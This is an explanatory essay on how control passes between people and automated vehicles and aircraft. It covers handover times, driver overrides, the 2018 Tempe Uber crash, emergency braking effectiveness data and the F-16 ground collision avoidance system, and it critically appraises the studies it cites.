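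A rule makes joining a platoon mandatory, and the driver has to hand over control by a certain point on the road. Researchers studied a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they expected motorways to have separate automated lanes. Lu and colleagues report that Levitan and colleagues wanted drivers to hand over control before entering such a lane. Buck and Yenamandra found that entry was more time-efficient for the traffic if the system started the transfer. A transfer started by the system would be an automation override, so traffic would flow better but the driver would lose the choice.

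### How long a handover takes

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, timed transfers in both directions. Eriksson and colleagues compared this simulator study with driving on the road. Twenty-six people drove on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). Every 30 to 45 seconds, a symbol and a voice message indicated either that automation was available or that they should resume control. They were to comply only when they felt it was safe. While the car drove itself, they watched the road on one drive and read *National Geographic* on another.

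| Setting | Median handover time (range) | Median takeover time (range) |
|---|---|---|
| simulator, watching the road | 4.20 s (2.82–23.88) | 4.57 s (1.98–25.75) |
| simulator, reading | 4.41 s (2.93–23.22) | 6.06 s (3.18–20.99) |
| Tesla on a motorway | 3.18 s (1.33–25.16) | 3.08 s (1.21–15.41) |

Handover isn't noticeably quicker than takeover, even if it is simpler. Drivers who had not been reading took about as long to hand over control as to resume it, both in the simulator and on the road. In the Tesla, handover times also varied more. The middle half spanned 2.83 seconds, compared with 1.16 for takeovers. Some drivers may have been waiting for a suitable moment, as the instructions allowed. The researchers also timed each transfer until the car's display showed the new mode, so handover times would include any delay in Autopilot switching on.

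Reading did not significantly affect handover times. We can learn little about distracted drivers from this result, because participants read only while the automation was driving. They had put the magazine down and gone back to steering by the time the car offered to drive again.

Toffetti and colleagues had already counted how many of their drivers switched the automation on within five seconds, although Eriksson's thesis calls the later handover measurements the first of their kind. The later study adds exact times and, more usefully, shows how slow some handovers are. At 70 mph, a car travels 131 m in the median handover time of 4.2 seconds and 747 m in the slowest time of 23.88 seconds. If an automated lane began 300 m after the prompt, most drivers would be ready, but some would still be driving manually when they reached it and would need an ordinary lane to stay in.

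Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should not plan for the average driver. The thesis cites the common practice in equipment design of accommodating people from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If designers set handover times this way, one driver in twenty would still be too slow, so the system would need a safe way to handle a driver who misses the deadline.

Handovers were about a second faster on the road than in the simulator. Drivers on the road may have sensed more risk, but they also had a stalk instead of a touch screen and, unlike the simulator drivers, had used driver assistance before. Eriksson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of handover times and take it as strong evidence that the simulator is valid. But they first sorted each set from shortest to longest, which makes a high correlation very likely for any two sets with many short times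 and a few long ones. The correlation shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but it does not show that a driver who is slow in a simulator will be slow on a motorway.

### When drivers choose to hand over

These experiments prompted drivers to hand over, so they provide little evidence of when people would do it unasked. Researchers have mostly studied that question using adaptive cruise control, which has been on sale long enough to have ordinary users. Lu and colleagues cite several studies of when, where and why drivers switch it on or off, and suggest that researchers could concentrate on such questions because the transfers are routine and rarely critical. Some used the findings to model traffic flow, which changes with every switch if the system and the driver keep different distances from the car ahead. Varotto and colleagues distinguish mandatory from discretionary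 transfers for adaptive cruise control too.

The results are difficult to apply to a level 3 car. With cruise control on, the driver still steers and watches the road, so she can correct a bad decision almost at once. A driver who wants to read in a level 3 car is deciding whether she can stop watching the road, perhaps for an hour. The thesis suggests that weather, traffic, roadworks and doubts about the automation may make her hesitate to hand over control. This is a plausible explanation for the slow handovers, but the experiment did not vary any of those conditions.

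The drivers in Toffetti and colleagues' experiment almost always accepted the offer to switch to automated driving, but people in a simulator have come to try the automation and are in no danger if it fails. An owner on a wet road with her children in the back may be more selective. She may also become less careful after a hundred uneventful journeys, and a single simulator session can't show that change.

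### Mode confusion and systems used outside their limits

Even when the car accepts control, the driver may be mistaken about how much of the driving it has taken over. Morgan and colleagues class such mode errors as errors caused by equipment design. Van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen see mode confusion and excessive reliance on automation as new risks of the intermediate levels. Mode confusion is especially awkward in a car that offers several levels. For example, a driver presses the button expecting level 3, gets level 2 because the road is unsuitable for level 3, and starts to read. The car steers and controls its speed as she expected, so nothing about its movement shows that she should be watching the road.

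Using fewer mode names gives drivers less to learn, but it can hide differences in what the car controls. MEDIATOR's display, for example, uses "assisted driving" for a mode comparable to SAE levels 1 and 2. A level 1 car automates either steering or speed, while a level 2 car automates both, so a driver can't tell from the label alone whether to keep steering.

In a 2020 experiment by Boos and colleagues, participants missed a silent failure of the automation and ended up on the hard shoulder. This shows that people can be wrong about which mode the car is in for long enough to leave their lane. It doesn't show how often this mistake begins with a handover, because the automation had been working before it failed.

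A system can also accept control when it should refuse. Eriksson and colleagues mention a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla with Autopilot on hit a lorry's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, reported in 2017 that the lorry had been crossing the road in front of the car. Autopilot was not designed for roads with crossing traffic, but the car allowed drivers to use it there. The agency recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which would mean that the system checks the type of road before accepting control.

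Crash investigations can establish that a car accepted control where it shouldn't have, and sometimes why the driver relied on it, but not how common this is, because nobody investigates journeys that end safely. An estimate would need records of every time drivers switched the system on, with the road and weather at the time, and a separate way to find out what the drivers believed they had handed over.

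### Whether handover is the safer direction

Lu and colleagues suggest that researchers have concentrated on takeovers because a late or poor response can lead directly to a crash. An optional handover with a clear confirmation does carry less of this risk, because the driver is attentive when the transfer begins and keeps control if the system does not engage.

It is less convincing for mandatory handovers, because if the system refuses control, the person left in control may be unconscious a minute later. It also covers only the moment of transfer. In the Florida crash, the driver may have switched Autopilot on without any problem. The harm came later, when the car met a situation it wasn't designed for and the driver didn't intervene. Researchers would normally study that as a failure to monitor or to resume control, although it wouldn't have happened if the system had refused control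 at the start. Research on takeovers is therefore likely to include some of the dangers of handovers.

Most direct measurements are of how fast drivers press a button, not whether they wait for the confirmation or understand it. Handover is also less well defined than takeover. Wintersberger and colleagues suggest detailed start and end points for timing a transfer to the driver, such as a 2-degree movement of the steering wheel, but their table has no equivalent for a transfer to the system. Researchers could safely test whether drivers wait for the confirmation by having a simulated car silently refuse one handover in ten, then recording how many drivers let go of the wheel and how long they take to notice the refusal.

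## Human override: taking control without being asked

In a human override, the driver decides to take control without a signal from the car. By contrast, when a car refuses a handover or requests a takeover, its software has detected something it can't handle. Turning off a camera's autofocus and stopping an AI agent partway through a task are also human overrides.

### Three reasons to step in

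A driver may take control because she prefers to drive, perhaps to overtake or leave the motorway. Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, suggest that drivers may also do so to relieve boredom. A driver may also have noticed a failure that the car hasn't reported, such as not detecting a stopped lorry. Or she may wrongly believe the car has failed. For example, if it is a little slow to brake for a queue, she may brake hard even though it would have stopped in time.

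A driver can't always tell a real failure from an imagined one, so she may take control when the automation is working or leave it in control when it has failed.

| | Driver takes control | Driver leaves the system on |
|---|---|---|
| System is failing | needed override | missed override |
| System is working | needless override, unless she just wants to drive | no transfer |

A record of the controls shows that the operator braked, but not why. Uber tried to collect some of the reasons in its self-driving test cars, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. After an override, a tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds. The operator pressed "Critical" if she had stepped in because of a possible hazard, and "Autonomy" if she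 had stepped in when there was no hazard, usually because the car had done something odd. Neither icon shows whether she was right to step in. Her override changed what happened next, so finding out what the car would have done requires replaying the scene in a simulation.

### How a system recognises an override

A system has to infer an override from the driver's physical actions. In Uber's test cars, the operator could end the automation by braking, steering, accelerating, pushing down a red knob on the centre console or unfastening the seat belt. Pressing a knob or button is hard to misinterpret, but the driver has to reach for it. Drivers would use the wheel and pedals in an emergency anyway, though they can move them by accident.

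Designers set a threshold that the driver's input must pass before the automation switches off, such as a minimum angle or turning force on the steering wheel. If the threshold is too low, a driver can switch the automation off by knocking the wheel with her knee, and if she doesn't notice, nobody is steering. A threshold that is too high makes her push against the motor that keeps the car in its lane. When the motor cuts out, she is suddenly pushing too hard, and the car may swerve further than she intended.

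A system can filter out accidental knocks by ignoring brief inputs, but this delays the override, and a car at 130 km/h travels 18 m in half a second. Another option is to require two signals together. In Maggi and colleagues' simulator, drivers had to put their hands on the wheel and press a button, which is fine for an unhurried transfer but awkward in an emergency.

No single threshold suits every moment, because the same touch can be deliberate or accidental. A hand on the wheel is probably deliberate just after a takeover request, but more likely to be accidental when the driver has been reading for an hour without one. This is a good reason for the United Nations rules to make it easier to end the automation during a request.

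The 1994 crash of China Airlines Flight 140 shows the danger of automation that no amount of manual input will disengage. The autopilot was in a mode for abandoning a landing, and in that mode it ignored manual control inputs. The pilots tried to continue the landing, and their commands conflicted with the autopilot's until the aircraft stalled. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot on that type of aircraft so that it would not ignore a manual override. Whether or not a person's override should always prevail, pilots need to know when it won't.

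### What changes when the driver starts the transfer

Lu and colleagues expected drivers who start a transfer to be ready for it, but Maggi doubted this. His experiment with Romano and Carsten compared transfers that the driver starts with those that the system starts.

Sixteen people used a desktop simulator with a single screen and a force-feedback steering wheel. Each made 12 transfers. Before each one, the car drove itself for five minutes while they searched for arrows on a laptop. In some trials, a recorded voice then said "Please, take over." In the others there was no message, and participants had been told to take control after completing 280 searches. They took over only the steering, since cruise control kept managing the speed.

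The researchers also varied how much the car helped afterwards. Sometimes it gave up the steering at once. Otherwise it guided the wheel for 2, 7 or 15 seconds, either strongly to keep the car in the centre of the lane or weakly to stop it drifting out. Participants then had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in their blind spot.

| Average | Driver started the transfer | System started it |
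|---|---|---|
| time to take control | 9.5 s | 5.0 s |
| steering effort against strong guidance | 146 | 100 |
| steering effort with weak or no guidance | 92 | 87 |
| mental workload, out of 10 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Drivers took longer when they started the transfer themselves than when a recorded message prompted them, and they kept their hands on the wheel for 1.25 seconds more before asking for control. Maggi and colleagues think they were using the time to check the traffic and their own readiness. This is plausible, but the time for prompted transfers starts at the message, when participants still had to break off their search, while the time for transfers they started themselves starts after they had stopped searching.

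The firmest result is that drivers pushed 46% harder against strong guidance when they had started the transfer themselves. Steering effort did not differ significantly with weak guidance or none. Maggi and colleagues take the extra effort as a sign that these drivers were more engaged. It could equally be a sign of conflict, which is how they interpret high steering effort elsewhere in the paper. Both interpretations support their advice not to impose strong guidance on a driver who has chosen to take control. They also say that strong guidance made such drivers less comfortable, but comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of transfer.

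Other differences are less certain. The results for time, workload and the number of steering corrections after the lane change each had a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. With 16 people and so many measures, some of these could easily be due to chance. Who had started the transfer made no significant difference in the lane change itself, where participants could crash, but the length of the transition mattered. Crashes were 50% less frequent after 15 seconds of transition than after 2, although the single screen made it hard to see a car alongside.

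The "driver-initiated" transfers were also scripted. A participant who initiates a transfer at her 280th arrow is following the experimenter's instructions, not acting because she is impatient with a slow lorry or has noticed the car drifting.

*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* (Madigan, Louw and Merat, 2018) reports an experiment that gave drivers a more natural reason to act. The 29 participants drove on a motorway in a large simulator built around a real car, once manually, once with level 2 automation and once with level 3. Twelve times per drive, a vehicle pulled into their lane about 180 m ahead, travelling 20 mph (32 km/h) slower than they were, and they had to overtake it. At level 2 they had to take control to overtake. At level 3 they used the indicator and the car overtook by itself, so they were instructing the automation rather than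 overriding it.

At level 2, drivers signalled 7.1 seconds after the slow vehicle appeared, compared with 6.0 seconds in manual driving and 5.9 at level 3. They also overtook more roughly than in manual driving, with peak sideways acceleration averaging 0.88 m/s² instead of 0.73, and their speed varied more. The difference in sideways acceleration shrank after about six overtakes but didn't disappear, and their speed never became steadier.

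These drivers had no arrows to search for and were under no time pressure, so the result counts against the idea that choosing when to take over is enough to make a driver ready. Madigan and colleagues conclude that the extra second was too short for drivers to regain full awareness of the situation, but they didn't measure awareness, and they also offer another explanation. Most drivers ended the automation by turning the wheel, which worked only if they turned it more than 2 degrees, and this may have made their path sharper. If so, the threshold caused part of the roughness, and a designer could reduce that roughness without making drivers more attentive.

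The absolute differences were small, and the overtaking lane was always empty. A rough lane change might matter more with a car alongside, but drivers might also take more care. The two experiments are broadly consistent, though neither included all three conditions of override, requested takeover and manual driving. A driver who chooses to take control seems more involved than one who responds to a request, but still drives less smoothly than someone who has been driving throughout.

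### Failures that nobody notices

Participants in both experiments knew that they had to act. When automation fails silently, a person has to notice the problem before deciding what to do. How often people miss a silent failure depends heavily on the failure and on what they are doing. In Flemisch and colleagues' experiment, all the drivers who relied on automatic steering left the road when it failed just before a curve. In Merat and colleagues' experiment, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation silently switched off, although this was strictly a takeover.

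Neither result is a general rate for missed overrides, because drivers have less time to notice a failure on a curve than when the car drifts slowly on a straight road. The NTSB reviewed research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. People check such systems less closely, which researchers call automation complacency. An experiment with several failures an hour therefore tends to overstate how vigilant people would be with a car that fails once a year.

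### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe. The operator was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, and step in if necessary. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

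| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | classes her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle | looking down |
| 1.2 s | recognises that a collision is imminent, holds back braking for one second | still looking down, looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | looking at the road |
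| 0.02 s | automation ends | begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software could track the pedestrian but could not predict her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the car was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert the operator. If its permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would slow only gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

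An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, according to the NTSB. The car came out of a curve 243 feet (74 m) before the point of impact, and investigators calculated that maximum braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. This looks cautious. At 20 m/s, braking at 9 m/s², the car needed about 22 m to stop, so she could have started braking as late as

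(74 − 22) / 20 = 2.6 seconds

after the curve. By the time she looked up, even an instant response could not have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian.

She had been looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no input. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

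Earlier in the same trip, the system had alerted her that it was about to disengage, and she took control three seconds later. One response proves little, but it illustrates how much more an override demands. She could respond to the alert without having watched the road, but she had to be watching already to save the pedestrian.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That description is only partly right, because she had placed the phone in the console before setting off, and Bainbridge described an involuntary loss of attention in people watching a quiet display. But she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and watching television seems less reckless than it is when the system usually works. The crash is weak evidence of how well a conscientious monitor would do.

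The Uber crash is better evidence about supervision. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. When it checked, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. About five months before the crash, it also stopped putting a second person in each car. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and weak precautions against complacency among the contributing causes.

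### Needless overrides

A driver who steps in at every doubt will miss few failures but will often interrupt a system that is working. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled when people should overrule an automated car. In their experiments, the car makes a suggestion and the driver accepts or rejects it. The driver's choice about whether to trust the car is similar to the one in a pure override, except that here the car prompts it.

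They first asked 315 people to rate possible outcomes from −10 to 10. One task was to decide whether to avoid a possible oncoming vehicle at a junction. These were the average ratings.

| | Avoiding is correct | Not avoiding is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The model weights each rating by the chance that the car's suggestion is right, *p*:

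value of a choice = *p* × rating if the suggestion is right + (1 − *p*) × rating if it is wrong

Suppose the car suggests that the driver doesn't need to avoid anything, and its suggestions are right 90% of the time. Accepting the suggestion has an expected value of 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, while overruling it has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so the driver should accept. At 60% accuracy, the values are 0.08 for accepting and 2.38 for overruling, so she should overrule. The two choices are equally good at about 79% accuracy.

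That figure depends on how bad a crash is, which a scale ending at −10 can't capture very well. If people rated failing to avoid a real vehicle at −100, and nothing else changed, overruling the car would be the better choice until it was about 98% accurate. The same override can therefore seem needless or sensible depending on the values used to judge it. The task description also gave lost time as the only consequence of avoiding a vehicle that wasn't there. On a motorway, a needless emergency stop could cause a rear-end crash.

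The researchers then tested how closely people's decisions matched the model. Two groups of 54 people watched a simulated drive and pressed keys to accept or reject suggestions. Without a time limit, the value of their choices averaged 15% below the best possible. With 2.5 seconds to decide, when the car claimed to be 90% accurate, the shortfall was 24%, and with half a second it was 49%.

It is less clear what hurried people did wrong. Zhang, Hong and colleagues report that hurried people often acted to avoid a collision when the car had said there was no need, which would be a needless override. But this is hard to reconcile with their report that people followed the car's suggestion in this task more often as time grew shorter. In the timed experiment, the suggestions were also designed to be right only half the time, despite the claim of 90%, so a participant who trusted the claim could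 choose sensibly and still be wrong.

In a further test with eight people, the car beeped only when the model predicted a poor decision. Participants achieved 79% of the best possible value, compared with 41% when the car beeped every time and 29% when it never beeped. The share of correct decisions, a more direct measure, was only 4% higher with selective beeps than when the car beeped every time. With so few people, we can conclude very little from that difference.

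The effect of an override is rarely measured, but a test of office printers reported in 2003 did so. A researcher kept printing after a printer indicated that its ink had run out, and got up to 38% more pages of good quality. The pages showed that he was right to override the printer, and a mistake would only have wasted some paper. Drivers don't get such clear feedback. Before the Tempe crash, another Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the operator's lane, and hit a parked car, though the override may have prevented a worse collision.

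### Whether the option to override makes a system safe

The option to override prevents harm only if several things go right in turn:

chance of catching a failure = chance of watching × chance of recognising it × chance of acting in time

Each chance assumes the previous step succeeded. If a driver is watching 66% of the time and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the other steps, she catches only 53% of failures. Most of the failures she misses happen while she is looking away, and a better brake pedal or a lower steering threshold won't help her catch those.

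Crash reports also leave out most successful overrides. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't. The operators may have prevented several collisions, but we can't infer from the number of crashes how many they prevented or how many overrides were needless.

The stronger objection is that a company may rely on the override instead of other protections. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because their radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path with its braking system on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

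When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. It also put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and limited the cars to 25 mph. The operators could still override the system, but if they failed to, the result was less likely to be fatal.

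## Automation override: the system takes control from the person

An ordinary Volvo with emergency braking can brake for a pedestrian its driver hasn't seen. This is an automation override because the car controls its own speed for a second or two without the driver asking it to. Other systems take over more than the brakes, such as fighter aircraft that fly themselves out of a dive and cars that steer and stop when the driver no longer responds. Milder systems leave the person in control but limit what she can command.

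### Limits, interventions and full control

| System | What it does | Automation override? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | stops adding power at a set speed | no |
| Flight-envelope protection | keeps the pilot's commands within safe limits | mostly no |
| Automatic emergency braking | brakes for a second or two | yes, of speed |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | flies the aircraft until it is clear of the ground | yes, of the whole flight path |
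| Emergency stop | steers and brakes until the car has stopped | yes, if the person was driving |

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose until the wings meet the air at the steepest angle the system allows, which is short of a stall, and hold that angle. They also stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees. These limits depend on sensors, so the crew of Air France 447 lost their protection against stalling when the speed readings failed.

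An aircraft's computers move the control surfaces in ordinary flight as well as when the pilot reaches a limit, so if moving the surfaces counted as control, the pilot would never have it. A better test is whether the system gives the person less of what she commanded or does something she didn't command. A lorry driver who presses the accelerator to the floor and gets only 90 km/h is still driving, though more slowly than she wanted. When a car brakes while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, it does something she didn't command.

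By this test, one part of the Airbus protection is an automation override, because it sets the engines to full thrust when the wings get too close to a stall, wherever the pilot has set the levers. The software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes was also an override, because it pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. Brake support that strengthens a driver's own braking is shared control, because the driver starts to brake and the car adds force. It is neither a limit nor an override.

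### How a car decides to brake

An emergency braking system uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It uses these measurements to calculate the time to collision. In a US government test described in PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), a car travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) comes up behind another doing a steady 20 mph (32 km/h) and has to brake without any help from the driver.

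The gap closes at 25 mph, or 11.2 m/s. When it is 45 m, the time to collision is

45 / 11.2 = 4.0 seconds

and the driver can still brake gently or change lanes, so the system has no reason to act. At 28 m she has 2.5 seconds left, and the car might sound a warning. If the car can brake at 9 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs

v² / 2a = 11.2² / (2 × 9) ≈ 7 m

to slow to the speed of the car in front. It covers that gap in 0.62 seconds, so this is the latest time to collision at which braking alone can prevent a crash. The table ignores the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force.

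| Time to collision when braking starts | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 16.8 m | no collision, 9.8 m to spare |
| 1.0 s | 11.2 m | no collision, 4.2 m to spare |
| 0.62 s | 7.0 m | no collision, nothing to spare |
| 0.4 s | 4.5 m | collision at 15 mph (24 km/h) |
| 0.2 s | 2.2 m | collision at 21 mph (33 km/h) |

Late braking still makes the collision less severe, and a car can pass the test despite hitting the target if it has lost enough speed first. On a wet road, where the car might decelerate at only 5 m/s², it would have to start braking 1.1 seconds before the collision instead of 0.62. A system that timed its braking for a dry road would brake too late to avoid the collision.

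The car can't predict whether the driver is about to steer. Suppose she needs to move 1.8 m sideways to miss the obstacle and can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s². The swerve takes 0.85 seconds at any speed. In the test, the last chance to steer comes before the last chance to brake, so the car can wait until it is too late for her to swerve and still brake in time. At 100 km/h towards a stationary car, the order is reversed. Braking has to start 1.5 seconds before the collision, when she still has more than half a second to begin a swerve. If the car waits until she can no longer swerve, it will hit the obstacle at about 67 km/h. At high speed, a system that always prevents the crash will therefore sometimes brake for drivers who were about to steer around the obstacle.

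### Why a fighter aircraft waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such crashes account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives some of the reasons. A hard turn can make a pilot black out or lose track of which way is up, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice how low he is.

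The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) responds to the aircraft's path, without trying to find out which of these has happened. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, scans the ground around the aircraft's present and projected position, and starts a recovery "at the last instant". In outline, it keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The pilot keeps control until that path is about to stop clearing the ground, at which point the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

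Some simplified numbers show how late this can be. Take an aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 250 m/s (900 km/h), and suppose that it recovers by pulling up at five times the force of gravity. After subtracting gravity itself, that leaves about 39 m/s² to bend its path upwards. The height it loses before it is level is

(v² / a) × (1 − cos 30°) = (250² / 39) × 0.134 ≈ 215 m

At 215 m, a pilot who did nothing would hit the ground in 1.7 seconds. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, recovery takes about 800 m of height. In the shallower dive, an aircraft that is upside down and needs a second to roll upright loses another 125 m. No fixed minimum height would work for all of these cases, because if it were high enough for the steep dive, the system would keep interrupting pilots who were flying low on purpose.

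Fighter pilots fly low and dive towards the ground as part of their job, so an automatic recovery that began too early could ruin an attack that was going well. One of the system's design rules at Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, is that it should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground. Waiting until the last moment also makes the decision easier, because a pilot who hasn't pulled up by then can't do so in time. Two seconds earlier, the system would have to predict whether the pilot was about to pull up.

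This leaves little room for error. If the map is wrong or the aircraft climbs less well than calculated, the recovery fails, so a practical system has to add some margin. The problem is harder for emergency braking because the car in front may turn off or speed up at any moment, whereas hills stay where they are and the air force can map them in advance.

According to India Strategic, a defence magazine, Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to act, takes control if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns it once the aircraft is on a safe path. Defence Blog, a news site, adds that the pilot can override the recovery. In the terms used here, the return of control is a takeover. It is risky if the pilot is still unconscious, and the system then has to be ready to act again.

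### Stopping for a driver who doesn't respond

Emergency stop systems in cars have more time, which they need to determine the driver's state. They measure how long it has been since she last used the controls. When that time passes a threshold, the car typically sounds warnings and may jerk the brakes to rouse her. If she still does nothing, the car steers itself and slows to a stop.

The stop is an automation override if the woman was steering and controlling the speed herself when she fainted, because the car takes both tasks from her. If a level 2 system was already doing both, she was only supervising, so neither task is transferred when the car stops itself. In a level 3 car, a similar stop would be the minimal risk manoeuvre that follows a failed takeover.

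Warning the driver before stopping the car limits the harm from a false alarm. A driver who has only been holding the wheel still on a straight, empty road can touch the pedals to prevent the stop. But at motorway speed, a car that nobody is steering is likely to leave its lane within seconds, so the system needs lane keeping during the warnings. Part of the override therefore happens before the stop begins. Stopping is also a poor solution in dense, fast traffic, although there are few better ones when the driver is unconscious.

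### How many crashes emergency braking prevents

PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts matched these records with police crash reports from 16 US states and found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash.

The data did not include how far or in what traffic each car had travelled. To allow for this, the study compared crashes in which a car hit the one in front with crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. A car's own emergency braking should affect the first kind but not the second, so the second kind gives a measure of how much the car was on the road.

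| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

On these raw counts, cars with emergency braking have 58% fewer front-to-rear crashes than expected. Some of the difference comes from other things, such as who buys newer cars and where they drive them. After adjusting for the driver's age, the weather, the model year and other factors, PARTS estimated the reduction at 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The estimated reduction rose from 46% in cars from 2015–2017 to 52% in those from 2021–2023.

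Later that year, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) used the same data to look at injuries.

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| with a moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| with a serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

It isn't obvious why the reduction is smaller for the worst crashes. High speed may not be the reason, because the first report found that emergency braking was less effective on roads with low speed limits. It was also less effective when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, a bus or a large lorry, and hitting one of these is probably more likely to kill someone than hitting another car. Darkness, bends and wet roads reduced the benefit too.

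The intervals are narrow because the sample is very large, but they cover only random error. The comparison assumes that emergency braking doesn't make a car more likely to be hit from behind, but sudden braking might. If it does, cars with the system will appear to have been on the road more than they were, and the estimate will be too high. PARTS cites comparisons based on miles travelled that support the assumption. A system in use may also prevent more crashes than estimated, because the analysts knew only whether the factory had fitted it, not whether the driver had left it on.

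A more important limitation for the study of transfers is that every car with emergency braking also had a forward collision warning. Some drivers must have heard the warning and braked themselves, in which case no transfer of control took place. The 49% is the combined effect of the warning and the emergency braking, and the study can't show how much of it came from the override.

The benefit for pedestrians and cyclists is much smaller. Cars that could brake for pedestrians had 9% fewer frontal crashes with either group (interval 3% to 14%). Cars with lane keeping assistance, which steers a drifting car back, had only 5% fewer single-car crashes off the road (3% to 8%), and cars with a lane departure warning alone had 2% fewer (−1% to 5%). The intervals for the two lane systems overlap, so these results are weak evidence that intervening works better than warning.

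### How many pilots the system has saved

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since the air force began fitting it in September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. There are more pilots than aircraft presumably because one of the F-16s had two seats. The system saved two pilots in the first four months. It pulled the first out of a steep gun attack on a ground target at "the very last possible second", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a meeting with a trainee who had passed out from the force of a manoeuvre and survived because of the system.

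These counts have no control group or confidence interval, and they come from organisations that developed the system. They are still fairly convincing, because the system intervenes so late that it is clearer what would otherwise have happened. A driver whose car brakes two seconds before a possible collision might have braked a moment later, but an unconscious pilot whose aircraft recovers at the last instant would almost certainly have died without the system. The evidence is a little weaker for a conscious pilot, who may have had slightly more time than it seems because of the software's margin.

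DefenceTalk, a defence news site, reported an early forecast that the system would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the aircraft's remaining life. It has already saved more than 10 people. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths of this kind, but a list of saves can't confirm that figure because it leaves out crashes that happened despite the system. It also leaves out the times the system took control from a pilot who didn't need help.

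### Braking for nothing

In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles in the United States because their front-camera software could apply the brakes too early. According to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026), the company had received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. That is about one report for every 1,100 vehicles, though many false activations probably go unreported.

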